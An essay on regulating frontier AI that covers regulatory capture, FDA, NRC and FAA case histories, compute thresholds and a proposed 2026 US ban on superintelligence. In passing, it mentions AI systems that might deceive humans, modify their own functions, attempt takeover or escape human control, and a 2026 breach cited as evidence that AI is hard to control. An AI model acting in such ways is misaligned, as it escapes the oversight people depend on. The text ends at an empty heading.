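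Stigler's examples were stronger than his statistics. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. When Stigler tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws sooner, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust".

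Frontier AI seems to fit Stigler's theory well, with a handful of rich companies on one side and the whole public on the other. The theory also suggests a self-interested reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to ask for regulation, since a long safety review costs a newcomer proportionately more. Sam Peltzman, a later Chicago economist, makes the milder point that even useful safety rules can have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of his examples: drug trials, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the US banking reforms of 2010, whose costs drove many smaller banks out of business. OpenAI's proposal to exempt start-ups answers only part of this worry, because a start-up would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious rival.

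Moss and Carpenter think that firms now try to weaken or remove regulation, which they call corrosive capture, more often than they use it to keep rivals out. They also describe cultural capture, in which officials adopt the industry's views and sincerely believe that they serve the public by helping it. An AI agency that recruits from AI companies, as it probably must to close the knowledge gap, would be especially prone to cultural capture.

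### One-sided blame

A regulator who wants to keep the job will learn to fear approving a harmful product much more than blocking a helpful one. People hurt by an approved product can be identified and can testify to Congress, but most of the people who would have benefited from a blocked one never find out what they missed.

Suppose a harmful release does the public 100 units of harm and a safe one brings 10 units of benefit. If p is the chance of harm, approval is right when (1 − p) × 10 is greater than p × 100, or when p is below 10/110, about 9%. An official who gets credit for only a tenth of the benefit counts it as 1 and approves only when p is below 1/101, about 1%. A captured official who counts only a tenth of the harm treats it as 10 and approves whenever p is below 50%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a million units of harm.

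| Regulator | Share of the benefit counted | Share of the harm counted | Approves below this chance of harm, if harm costs 100 | Approves below this chance of harm, if harm costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | All | All | 9.1% | 0.001% |
| Blamed for harm, little credited for benefit | A tenth | All | 1.0% | 0.0001% |
| Captured | All | A tenth | 50% | 0.01% |

In the first case, the harm is the ordinary 100. A model with a 5% chance of causing it is worth releasing, because the average gain is 4.5, but the blame-averse official refuses. The captured official approves a model with a 30% chance of harm, even though the average loss is 23. An official under both pressures, who counted only a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, would return to the correct cutoff of 9%. Nobody should design an agency to rely on this, because the two pressures would cancel out only by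 luck.

Delay is less wasteful if somebody uses the time to learn. Suppose again that the chance of harm is 5%, and that waiting a year would cut the benefit from 10 to 9 but reveal for certain whether the model is harmful. Approving now is worth 4.5 on average. Waiting and then approving only a safe model is worth 0.95 × 9, or about 8.6. If nobody learns anything during the year, the public loses almost 1. Sceptics are right to ask what an agency does during a delay as well as how long it lasts.

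### When the harm is a catastrophe

If the harm from a catastrophe were a million, an impartial regulator would stop at a 0.001% chance of it. Even the timid official, keeping the old limit of 1%, would then be a thousand times too lax. At a 1% chance, the average loss would be about 10,000, for a benefit of 10.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, bases his defence of regulators on this point. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, he relays the argument that regulation fails in a predictable direction, usually stopping bad things but also good ones. That would be a depressing trade if the worst AI could do were produce more spam, but someone who fears that AI could destroy the world might accept it.

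The argument has force, but the thresholds in the last column can't be used as they stand. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs about 300,000 independent trials in a row without one, and the trials have to resemble real use. No examiner can run that many realistic tests of a takeover attempt. A regulator who applied the formula strictly would therefore refuse every model, and one who didn't would have to rely on judgement, which fear of blame and regulatory capture can again distort.

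Refusing to approve an AI system can also carry large risks. Alexander estimates a 20% or so chance that AI destroys the world, but a more than 50% chance of catastrophe or social collapse within a century without it. These are one writer's guesses, but if he is even roughly right, a permanent ban would also be risky. He is more sympathetic to short, carefully tailored pauses. The possibility of irreversible harm is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before a particular release, but a much weaker reason to leave an agency with no duty ever to approve one.

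### Reactors, drugs and aircraft

Alexander's first example of a cautious regulator is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975. He makes two common claims about it that need correcting. He writes that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since 1975, but a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. He also writes that the NRC prevented any plant from being built until 2023, but dozens of reactors ordered earlier went into service after the NRC began work, including two at Watts Bar in Tennessee that started up as late as 1996 and 2016.

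An accurate history of American nuclear power still helps the sceptics. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and no American commercial reactor has had as serious an accident since. But after the late 1970s utilities ordered no new reactors for decades, and the one that opened at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 was the first in a generation to be built from scratch. Regulation explains only part of this decline. It raised costs, but so did high interest rates and poor project management, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast. The case does illustrate one-sided blame, though, because nobody called on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to explain the deaths from air pollution caused by coal plants that ran in place of reactors.

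The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a clearer success. In 1960 and 1961 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe.

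Peltzman estimated in 1974 that the stricter law had cut the yearly flow of new drugs by about 60% and delayed drugs by two years or more, according to Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, a paper by a think tank that campaigns against regulation. Some of the missing drugs may have been useless, so the 60% may overstate the loss. The delay is harder to excuse. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), an audit for Congress, traced 132 applications that companies had filed in 1975. The law set a limit of 180 days unless both sides agreed to extend it, but the 69 applications that the FDA had approved by May 1979 took 20 months on average, and only one was approved within six months.

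The auditors also picked 14 important drugs and found that 13 had reached patients in at least one other country first. Propranolol, then a major advance against high blood pressure, was available in Britain more than seven years earlier. They blamed the delays on vague guidelines and incomplete applications, but also on intense scrutiny from Congress and consumers and on the agency's own conservatism. Some other countries used expert committees, whose standing helped shield the regulator from political pressure.

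An oral history published by the FDA describes a 1974 hearing at which several of the agency's reviewers also complained of being pushed to approve drugs they thought unproven or even unsafe. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund faster reviews, and approvals now take much less time than they did in the 1970s. But the fees also make the agency partly dependent on the industry it regulates, which increases the risk of capture.

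Whether the FDA is too cautious seems to depend on the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, compared the harm from approving an ineffective drug with the harm from rejecting an effective one. The usual standard for a trial allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug passes. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis, they calculated that the best limit would be 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, 2.5% was too lenient. An AI regulator that applied one standard to every kind of model and danger would likewise be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

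The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) failed in the opposite direction. It has too few engineers to inspect every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees certify much of the work on its behalf. Boeing staff did this for parts of the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new flight-control software that could repeatedly push its nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline crews would need.

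Blame made the FAA cautious too late. It let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, and after the second it grounded the fleet only once China and the European Union had done so. It then kept the planes grounded for 20 months. The agency had tried to make up for its lack of expertise by using Boeing's experts, so it depended on Boeing's honesty. If the FAA is to be a model for AI, as Amodei suggests, outside testers can therefore replace government engineers only if the developer can't hire, pay or dismiss them.

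The three records don't support Alexander's idea that regulators fail in one predictable direction. Excessive caution seems most likely when a product is new and its maker has few allies, while a long relationship with a manufacturer can lead to leniency. An AI agency could well be hard on an unknown developer and easy on OpenAI, which would combine the harms of excessive caution and leniency.

### How much capture is too much

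Moss and Carpenter reply to Stigler that capture comes in degrees. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, after subtracting both the rule's costs and the damage done by industry influence. Otherwise it is strong. If a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, influence that does 30 in damage leaves the public 30 better off, while influence that does 70 in damage leaves it 10 worse off. They think abolishing a rule is justified only if capture is strong and nobody can repair the rule, and they suspect that strong capture is rare.

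Critics can also mistake an ordinary decision for a captured one. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasters, and scholars came to see this as a favour to existing stations. Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for that. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the refusal. Even ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, ran an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article that lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five weaknesses.

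Agencies that resist capture tend to have their own scientists, court review of their decisions, and journalists who cover them. Moss and Carpenter also mention officials whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Dividing an industry among several regulators makes collusion harder, but it can leave each agency with too few experts and therefore more reliant on the companies. That is a real danger in AI, where few people have the expertise.

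The reply is persuasive about regulation in general, but some of these defences would be weaker for AI. Reporters and judges can't easily check a decision that rests on trade secrets or classified tests. Capture would also be very hard to prove under a vague law. Carpenter, in another ProMarket essay, suggests judging the public interest by what the statute was meant to achieve, so that capture means bending policy away from that purpose. If a statute only tells an agency to keep AI "safe", almost any decision will fit that purpose.

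### Regulating companies instead of models

Even an honest and expert agency needs a rule for deciding which developers to oversee. Most proposals have based that rule on the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds made sense while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. At that time, regulators could watch for large chip purchases and predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

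The link between training compute and capability has loosened. In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September, the same month OpenAI introduced o1. That model does better on many tasks when it gets more computing power to work through a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell outside the bill.

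A threshold can also catch too much, because as computing gets cheaper, ordinary models cross it and take up inspectors' time. Raising the threshold regularly would help, but someone still has to decide what counts toward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, or used in a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier point. They also imagine a regulated model discovering a better design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Companies could exploit any ambiguity to stay just under the threshold, and inspectors would spend their time checking companies' calculations.

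Legislators could instead make the rules apply once a model shows dangerous behaviour. But experts disagree about how to measure such behaviour, and developers would have a good reason not to look for it if finding it triggered regulation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company rather than each product. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with finance, where products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can work product by product because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

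This approach would cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. It would also apply before a model goes on sale, so it could have covered the internal test behind the Hugging Face breach. The bills in Congress would probably have missed that test. A spending threshold will need updating too, but legislators can follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

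The proposal specifies which companies would answer to the regulator, but not what the regulator could require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from simple disclosure to inspections and licences like those for nuclear plants, without choosing among them. The proposal also doesn't fix the other problems with regulators. The same few companies would deal with the same officials year after year, which is how cultural capture tends to develop. McCarty's main example of regulators who can't keep up is finance, the industry Ball and Ramakrishnan take as a model.

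A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such a split would be obvious. They have no such answer for what to do once cheap models from small firms, below any sensible spending threshold, can help someone build a biological weapon. Governments might then want to restrict who can possess or use a powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such restrictions would seriously threaten personal liberty, and doubt that they would work for long without close cooperation between states.

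## The case that a pause gives governments too much control

A legal pause would bring forward the threat to personal liberty that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan, because the state would have to stop people from doing something profitable that gets cheaper every year. A critic can therefore object to a pause even if the enforcing agency would be honest and competent, since a competent agency would have more control over people than an incompetent one.

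The argument has five premises, which come from different writers.

1. A pause needs a public body to decide which systems to forbid, and political groups will compete to control that body. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued this about approval panels in 2023.
2. Enforcement requires surveillance of chips and research, and the surveillance must widen as AI gets cheaper. The economist Robin Hanson argues this in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (Hanson, 2026). In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose adds that a ban would drive research underground and abroad.
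3. Governments will exempt their own military and intelligence work. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok made this case in 2024, with nuclear technology as his precedent.
4. The leading companies will keep their lead, because a freeze stops smaller rivals from catching up. Several of those rivals complained of this in September 2026.
5. The pause that a legislature actually passes will be a hasty national one, without the treaty that careful advocates want. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, predicted this in spring 2026 in *Press Play To Continue*.

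If all five are true, a pause moves control over AI to officials and to the few companies they leave in business.

Pope and Belrose wrote for the same online debate in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model in public use. Both thought AI systems were fairly easy to control, and Pope thought they became more controllable as they grew. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 counts against that confidence. It weakens their political claims less, because those are about how officials behave.

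Their optimism also explains much of their disagreement with supporters of a pause. If developers can make AI obey, the main danger is whoever gives the orders, and a pause may put the wrong people in that position. If developers can't, nobody will control the strongest systems for long, and a pause may be worthwhile even if it makes the state more powerful.

### A bill that would halt development

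Until 2026, critics mostly argued against hypothetical pauses. On 3 September that year, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt work on "advanced AI", which it defines as any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The halt would start immediately and last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was "fully staffed" and had issued "clear rules". From then on, companies could build or sell advanced AI only if the department had granted them a charter.

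A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. Companies would submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

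Some people in the AI industry support the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who spoke only for himself. Their statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In September the newspaper said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump opposes slowing AI and could veto it. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban.

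The Sanders and Casar bill is still the best available test of the argument, because it contains nearly everything that worries the critics. It starts from a general prohibition and would make developers ask for permission, whereas Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a judge before it could block a single model.

### Who draws the line

In 2023, Pope argued against an approval panel like the FDA's, with broad freedom to judge whether proposed uses of AI were appropriate. Its members could veto any application they disliked, so control of the panel would be worth fighting over. He also noted that the panel would lose its reason to exist if everyone came to agree that somebody had made AI safe, so its officials would benefit from keeping the question open.

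Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks of announcing their bill, which shows how much a ban's scope can depend on a definition. Their first one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, their press release, which the Orlando Advocate ran as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system to exceed human performance across most domains to count as superintelligence.

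A model that only equals a competent person at law, coding and translation might fall under the first definition but probably not the second, so a few words may determine whether products already on sale are illegal. The first summary also listed "undermining" the US government as one way a system might disempower humanity. The later release mentions only overthrowing the government, which is safer wording because an official with a grudge could apply "undermining" very broadly.

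The bill's list of danger signs gives officials more discretion. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes the last as a warning sign to watch for, which is much weaker than a ban. Nearly any capable language model can deceive somebody. If the law bans such models outright, the department could find grounds to act against most of the industry and then choose which companies to pursue.

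Heavy penalties increase the power that vague wording gives the department. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is 90% sure that the law allows a new model that would earn it $5 billion. The 10% risk of dissolution is an expected loss of $50 billion, ten times the gain. The company will ask the department's permission even though it is probably in the right, so no court will rule on whether the department's reading was correct.

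Pope's remedy was to let a panel decide only on narrowly defined safety grounds, using the most objective measures available. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations fits that advice fairly well. It is a crude guide to danger, as earlier compute thresholds have shown, but an official can't bend it much to favor a friend. One commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a summary of that economist's case against AI regulation, prefers an international pause to detailed rules for the similar reason that a pause requires less technical competence from the government.

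That reply works for the pause itself, which leaves officials little to decide. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, they would gain more discretion when the pause ended and the department began to grant charters and approve releases. Critics who fear favouritism should perhaps worry more about this permanent licensing system than about the pause.

### Who ends the halt

Both conditions for ending the halt depend on the government. The president would nominate the department's secretary, the Senate would confirm the nominee, and Congress would pay for the staff. Any of them could prolong the halt by doing nothing. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases because successive presidents and the Senate failed to fill its seats. Thousands of appeals piled up. The "fully staffed" condition would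 also be hard to meet because AI companies pay far more for the experts the new department would need.

The same wording could also let a president cut the halt short. An administration that disliked the law could declare a small department fully staffed, issue a few pages of rules and let development resume. So the condition favours whoever runs the executive branch more clearly than it favours caution or speed. That discretion is closer to the critics' real complaint than the length of the pause is.

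In their press release, Sanders and Casar don't name the official who would declare the conditions met, or a court or committee that could review the declaration. If the statute doesn't either, a company could still use general US administrative law to ask a federal court to overturn an unreasonable decision or to order one that the department had delayed too long. But judges are much less willing to tell an agency whom to hire or what its rules should contain, and a lawsuit over "clear rules" could last longer than a product generation.

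In March, Sanders introduced an earlier bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026), which would stop construction until Congress enacted legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. No department could end the halt on its own. Legislators would have to vote in public, which makes the decision more accountable, but a deadlock in Congress could extend the ban indefinitely. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) lists this kind of shift from a temporary pause to a lasting one among the likely routes to an endless pause.

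Better drafting could fix most of these problems by naming who decides, setting a deadline and letting a court review both a decision and a failure to make one. But someone would still have to decide whether to lift the pause early, because a pause that officials could never lift early would be dangerous in another way.

### How far surveillance has to reach

Hanson rejects the word "pause" because he sees little sign that researchers are close to dramatic gains in controlling AI. Officials who wait for such gains may wait a very long time, and meanwhile the number of people they have to watch will grow. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, though the rate could be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold.

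That is the cost of using AI, which can fall faster than the cost of training it. The table therefore compares his rates with the eight-month halving that Carlsmith cites for training. The example is a system that costs $100 million when the pause begins.

| Years into the pause | Hanson's slowest rate (threefold a year) | Hanson's central rate (tenfold a year) | Training needs halve every eight months |
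|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 million | $10 million | $35 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million | $12.5 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $100,000 | $4.4 million |
| 5 | $410,000 | $1,000 | $550,000 |

At the central rate, a small firm could afford the forbidden system after two years, and a keen hobbyist could afford it soon after three. Under the training estimate, the authorities would have more time. A pause would also slow some of the progress behind these figures, because developers learn to be more efficient partly by training large models. But even in the slower columns, the cost falls by more than 95% in three years.

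A legal limit on training has to fall over time because training the same model takes fewer and fewer operations. By Carlsmith's figure, a model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the start of the pause would need about an eighth as many two years later. If Congress leaves the threshold alone, the ban gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. Congress could let the department lower the threshold, but the department would then gain authority over more companies each year without another vote.

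Hanson considers a regime that regulates only the most powerful systems, so that older capabilities become free of regulation as the frontier moves. He thinks this fails if the regime holds the frontier back, as a pause would, because more and more developers then catch up and come under the regime. He adds that agencies tend to expand their scope even when technology isn't changing, and that no natural line separates AI from other software. In the worst case, an AI regulator ends up supervising most computing.

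Belrose expects illegal laboratories to work inside the countries that pause while renting computing power in countries that don't. She also expects the least cautious researchers to join foreign companies, some of them working remotely from home, and lawful laboratories to look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. To catch the remote workers, a government would have to monitor network traffic and researchers as well as buildings.

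Supporters of a pause reply that monitoring a few large data centres is not monitoring citizens. For now they are right. Even Leicht, who opposes a pause, describes frontier AI as the product of an enormously complex supply chain that ends in huge data centres, and its developers as large organisations that a government can track. Belfield's chip checks would not reveal what users had typed.

The reply gets weaker as the pause gets longer. Two years in, inspectors might still manage with chip records and visits to large sites. After five, they might have to search for models that a small company could train, which would in practice require the surveillance that frightens Carlsmith. However the rules are drafted, governments could avoid this only by ending the pause or accepting that some developers will evade it.

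A pause also becomes harder to end the longer it lasts. Belrose notes that most proposals in 2023 would have paused work on software but not research on chips. If chips keep doubling in value for money every two and a half years, as they did from 2006 to 2021, they will be 16 times better value after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Lifting the pause all at once would then produce a sudden jump in capability. An official who feared that jump would have an honest reason to keep the pause a little longer, and the reason would get stronger each year.

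Hanson suspects that waiting would teach researchers little, since people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them. One reader replied that brilliant new insights may not be necessary. The reader attributes nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to foolish mistakes, which companies could avoid if they had time to use the safety methods they already know. If so, even a short pause could do some good, and it would need far less surveillance than a long one.

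### The state's own programmes

Tabarrok argues that politicians have little reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after the next election. He thinks they have strong reasons to want better weapons, intelligence and police tools, so he expects governments to regulate private developers while pushing their own projects forward.

Nuclear technology is his main evidence. Governments strictly controlled civilian reactors while racing each other to build nuclear weapons. The result was large arsenals and, as he saw it in 2024, a stagnant nuclear power industry. His second example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which environmental campaigners won at the height of their influence around 1970. By his account, better-organised interests later shaped the law's exemptions, which went to oil and gas drilling but not to solar and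 wind farms.

The comparison with reactors is a little unfair, because a reactor and a bomb are different products, while the same AI model may both write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's network. An exemption for AI could therefore be even more valuable. On the estimate Carlsmith cites, an exempt programme would get about eight times as much out of the same chips after two years, while everyone outside it made no progress.

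Sanders and Casar would forbid any "person or entity" from building superintelligence, but their one-page summary doesn't mention government programmes. If the statute uses the same words, it is unclear whether the ban would cover those programmes. US courts normally presume that "person" excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. "Entity" is broader, and a judge might read it either way. It is also hard to see how the penalties, prison and dissolution, would apply to the National Security Agency.

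Governments could openly justify an exemption from a pause, because respectable arguments for one already exist. In August 2026 Londoño wrote *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticising an earlier letter from Sanders. He argued that attackers can make up for weaker models with more labour, while defenders depend on the best models, so a pause would let attackers catch up. A minister who accepted this would probably let a few agencies and contractors keep working on cyber defence. Much of what they learned would also help with attacks.

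The best reply to Tabarrok is that a ban that also binds governments leaves officials with less AI to use, and he hasn't shown that such a ban is impossible. Congress could name federal agencies in the text and give cleared inspectors access to classified projects. Enforcement is the hard part, because the president who commands the armed forces would also appoint the head of the department that inspected them. Someone outside the executive branch would need to check that the government complied.

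Governments are already free to build military AI without a pause, as supporters can also point out. But today a government buys its strongest models from companies that also sell to its critics, courts and newspapers. Under a pause with a military exemption, those groups would be stuck with old systems while the government moved ahead.

### Whether a freeze protects the leaders

Complaints that a pause would help incumbents grew in September 2026, after the heads of several leading companies said they supported slowing down. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* collects the objections. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, a UAE-backed organization that he estimates is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the strongest model that day would dominate the market.

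Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, expects that smaller companies in a market closed to competition will have to sell themselves to the incumbent or go out of business. Nick Frosst of the Canadian start-up Cohere objected particularly to a slowdown that companies coordinate privately, because a few laboratories already have the most computing power, money and customers. Every critic here except Bedoya has a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the companies that want the freeze. NPR discloses that Anthropic helps fund it.

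In the same month, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this will delay improvements to paid subscriptions. The allegations are unproven and concern a private agreement. Antitrust law treats companies that restrain competition among themselves very differently from companies that obey an act of Congress. Londoño objects to the loss of cyber defences and medical research but does not discuss incumbents, although the Cato Institute is sometimes a natural ally in such disputes.

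Pope took almost the opposite view in 2023, that a pause applied equally to all the leading laboratories would probably make AI less centralised, because others could catch up. He thought pausing only half of them would let the other half pull ahead.

He and Bellamy can both be right, because the result depends on where the law sets the limit. Suppose the leader's model has a capability of 100 and its rival's has 80. A limit of 100 stops the leader from advancing but lets the rival catch up. A limit of 50 stops both from training better models than they have now, so the leader keeps selling its 100 against the rival's 80 for as long as the limit lasts. If the government also withdraws every model above 50, the two start again as equals, but their customers lose products they already use.

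The Sanders–Casar threshold looks like the second case. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the strongest models of 2026 are well above the limit. The sponsors speak of halting development, which suggests that most existing models would stay on sale. A newcomer could outperform GPT-4 below the threshold by training more efficiently, but it could not use as much computing power as the leaders did.

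Incumbents would still suffer financially, because they have raised money on the promise of better models. Leicht expects even a ban on new data centres to crash the AI market. A leading company that already earns enough from its current model might survive by spending less on the next one, but one with heavy debts might not. This kind of freeze is therefore more likely to protect the ranking of companies than their profits.

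### Enforcing a pause across borders

A national pause can stop only the developers within a country's reach. If the United States halts alone, Leicht expects the chips, money and researchers to move elsewhere and development to resume outside democratic control. He considers the present situation lucky because several private companies lead the field, which gives them reasons to compete for customers and staff, and because liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. A unilateral halt would lose those advantages.

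He therefore thinks a useful pause needs a treaty, and that America can't get one quickly because it has too little influence over its allies and too little leverage over China. Even one country that refused to join could offer itself as a haven for AI development and profit from it. Because domestic politicians work to an election calendar, he expects them to pass a moratorium once they have a majority, campaign on it, and promise to negotiate an international agreement later.

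The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which came about half a year after he wrote, fits this forecast fairly well. The domestic halt would begin at once, but the new department and the State Department would only have to pursue agreements with other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory halt without such an agreement. The sponsors would also use export controls on chips. Leicht had already criticised such controls in the March bill because they do nothing about chips already abroad and can't stop supply chains from moving over time.

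In another respect, Sanders and Casar's bill goes further than he expected, because it would restrict development itself. He predicted that the groups with the most lobbying power would shape any compromise, so safety advocates might get obstacles to release but no limits on what companies do internally. If Congress later traded away the limits on development, companies and the agencies that work with them would keep improving models that nobody else could see, which would be a bad result for anyone worried about concentrated power.

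Critics of Belrose accused her of a mistake similar to the one Leicht expects politicians to make. In a reply to her essay, one argued that serious advocates always wanted a stopgap while governments agreed on stronger international rules, not a temporary pause in a few countries. Another commenter saw no difference between the two, and in practice there may be none until other governments sign.

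Some American politicians and executives want an agreement with China. According to NPR, Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, favours a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI cannot escape human control. Amodei insists any deal must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not decide a war. The second kind of deal is easier to enforce, but it would hardly be a pause.

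Export controls and inspections can put pressure on a government that wants to stay on good terms with the United States, but they have less effect on one that doesn't. Belrose quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risk of human extinction from AI, who urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Few supporters of a pause would put it like that, but they still need to say what happens when a treaty forbids a country to build something it regards as vital to its defence and the country builds it anyway.

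Hanson thinks the answer amounts to a world government, because falling costs will soon mean the rules have to cover many nations, and existing global regulators can mostly only criticise. Nuclear arms control suggests he goes too far, since it has slowed the spread of the bomb for more than half a century without a world government. However, weapons-grade uranium is difficult to make, and it doesn't get ten times cheaper each year. An AI treaty between the United States and China could work for a while by covering the two countries' data centres, but many more countries would have to sign it later.

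The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 exempted five countries, which kept their nuclear weapons, and asked nearly everyone else to do without. Tabarrok would predict similar exemptions for AI, with America and China among the exempt countries. But rivalry could also make cheating harder. Chinese inspectors would have a strong reason to look for a secret Pentagon project, as American inspectors would for a Chinese one, while a domestic department might prefer not to look for its own government's secret projects. A properly verified treaty could therefore restrain the state's own programmes better than a national law does, though it is much harder to get, for the reasons Leicht gives.

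### Tyranny without a pause

The last reply is that AI may enable tyranny if nobody restrains it, and Pope's essay describes how this could happen. He argues that present societies depend on limits to how much a few people can control many others. AI systems have no rights and cost little, and their owners can reset and retrain them at will. A rich ruler could therefore buy loyal workers, whereas earlier rulers had to persuade or frighten people who might disobey. In an unfree country, such systems could read everyone's messages and recommend whom to imprison.

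If that is the danger, halting AI might delay it, so the critics' argument partly supports a pause. A pause that binds the state would keep the next generation of tools from everyone, including a would-be tyrant, but one that exempts the state would let him have them while others go without. Pope, however, thought GPT-4 was already good enough to detect forbidden opinions in people's writing. If he was right, a halt to training comes too late to prevent that abuse, and only a law against using AI for mass surveillance or censorship, which he recommended, would prevent it.

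The same comparison applies to the companies, which would keep their present power over AI if governments did nothing. That comparison doesn't justify a badly designed pause, though, and most of the premises depend on the pause's design.

| Premise | Does it hold for any pause? | What a better law could do |
|---|---|---|
| A public body gains power by drawing the line | Yes, but the amount of power varies | Use a measurable limit and let courts review how the halt ends |
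| Surveillance spreads | Yes, if the pause lasts for many years | Keep the pause short and restrict inspectors to large data centres |
| The state exempts itself | No, although the temptation is strong | Name government programmes in the ban and have outsiders inspect them |
| Leading companies keep their lead | No | Set the limit no lower than the best existing models, or withdraw those models |
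| Politicians pass a hasty national version | No, this is a forecast | Delay the halt until other major AI powers accept the same one |

These improvements conflict with each other. A limit high enough to let rivals catch up allows more developers to build models as dangerous as today's best. A halt that starts only once China agrees to it may never start. A short pause keeps surveillance narrow, but two years may not be enough to negotiate a treaty, let alone to learn how to control a superintelligence. Inspectors with access to classified AI projects would know more about the state's most powerful tools than most elected politicians do, so the inspectors would need oversight too.

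## What government AI testing bodies have achieved

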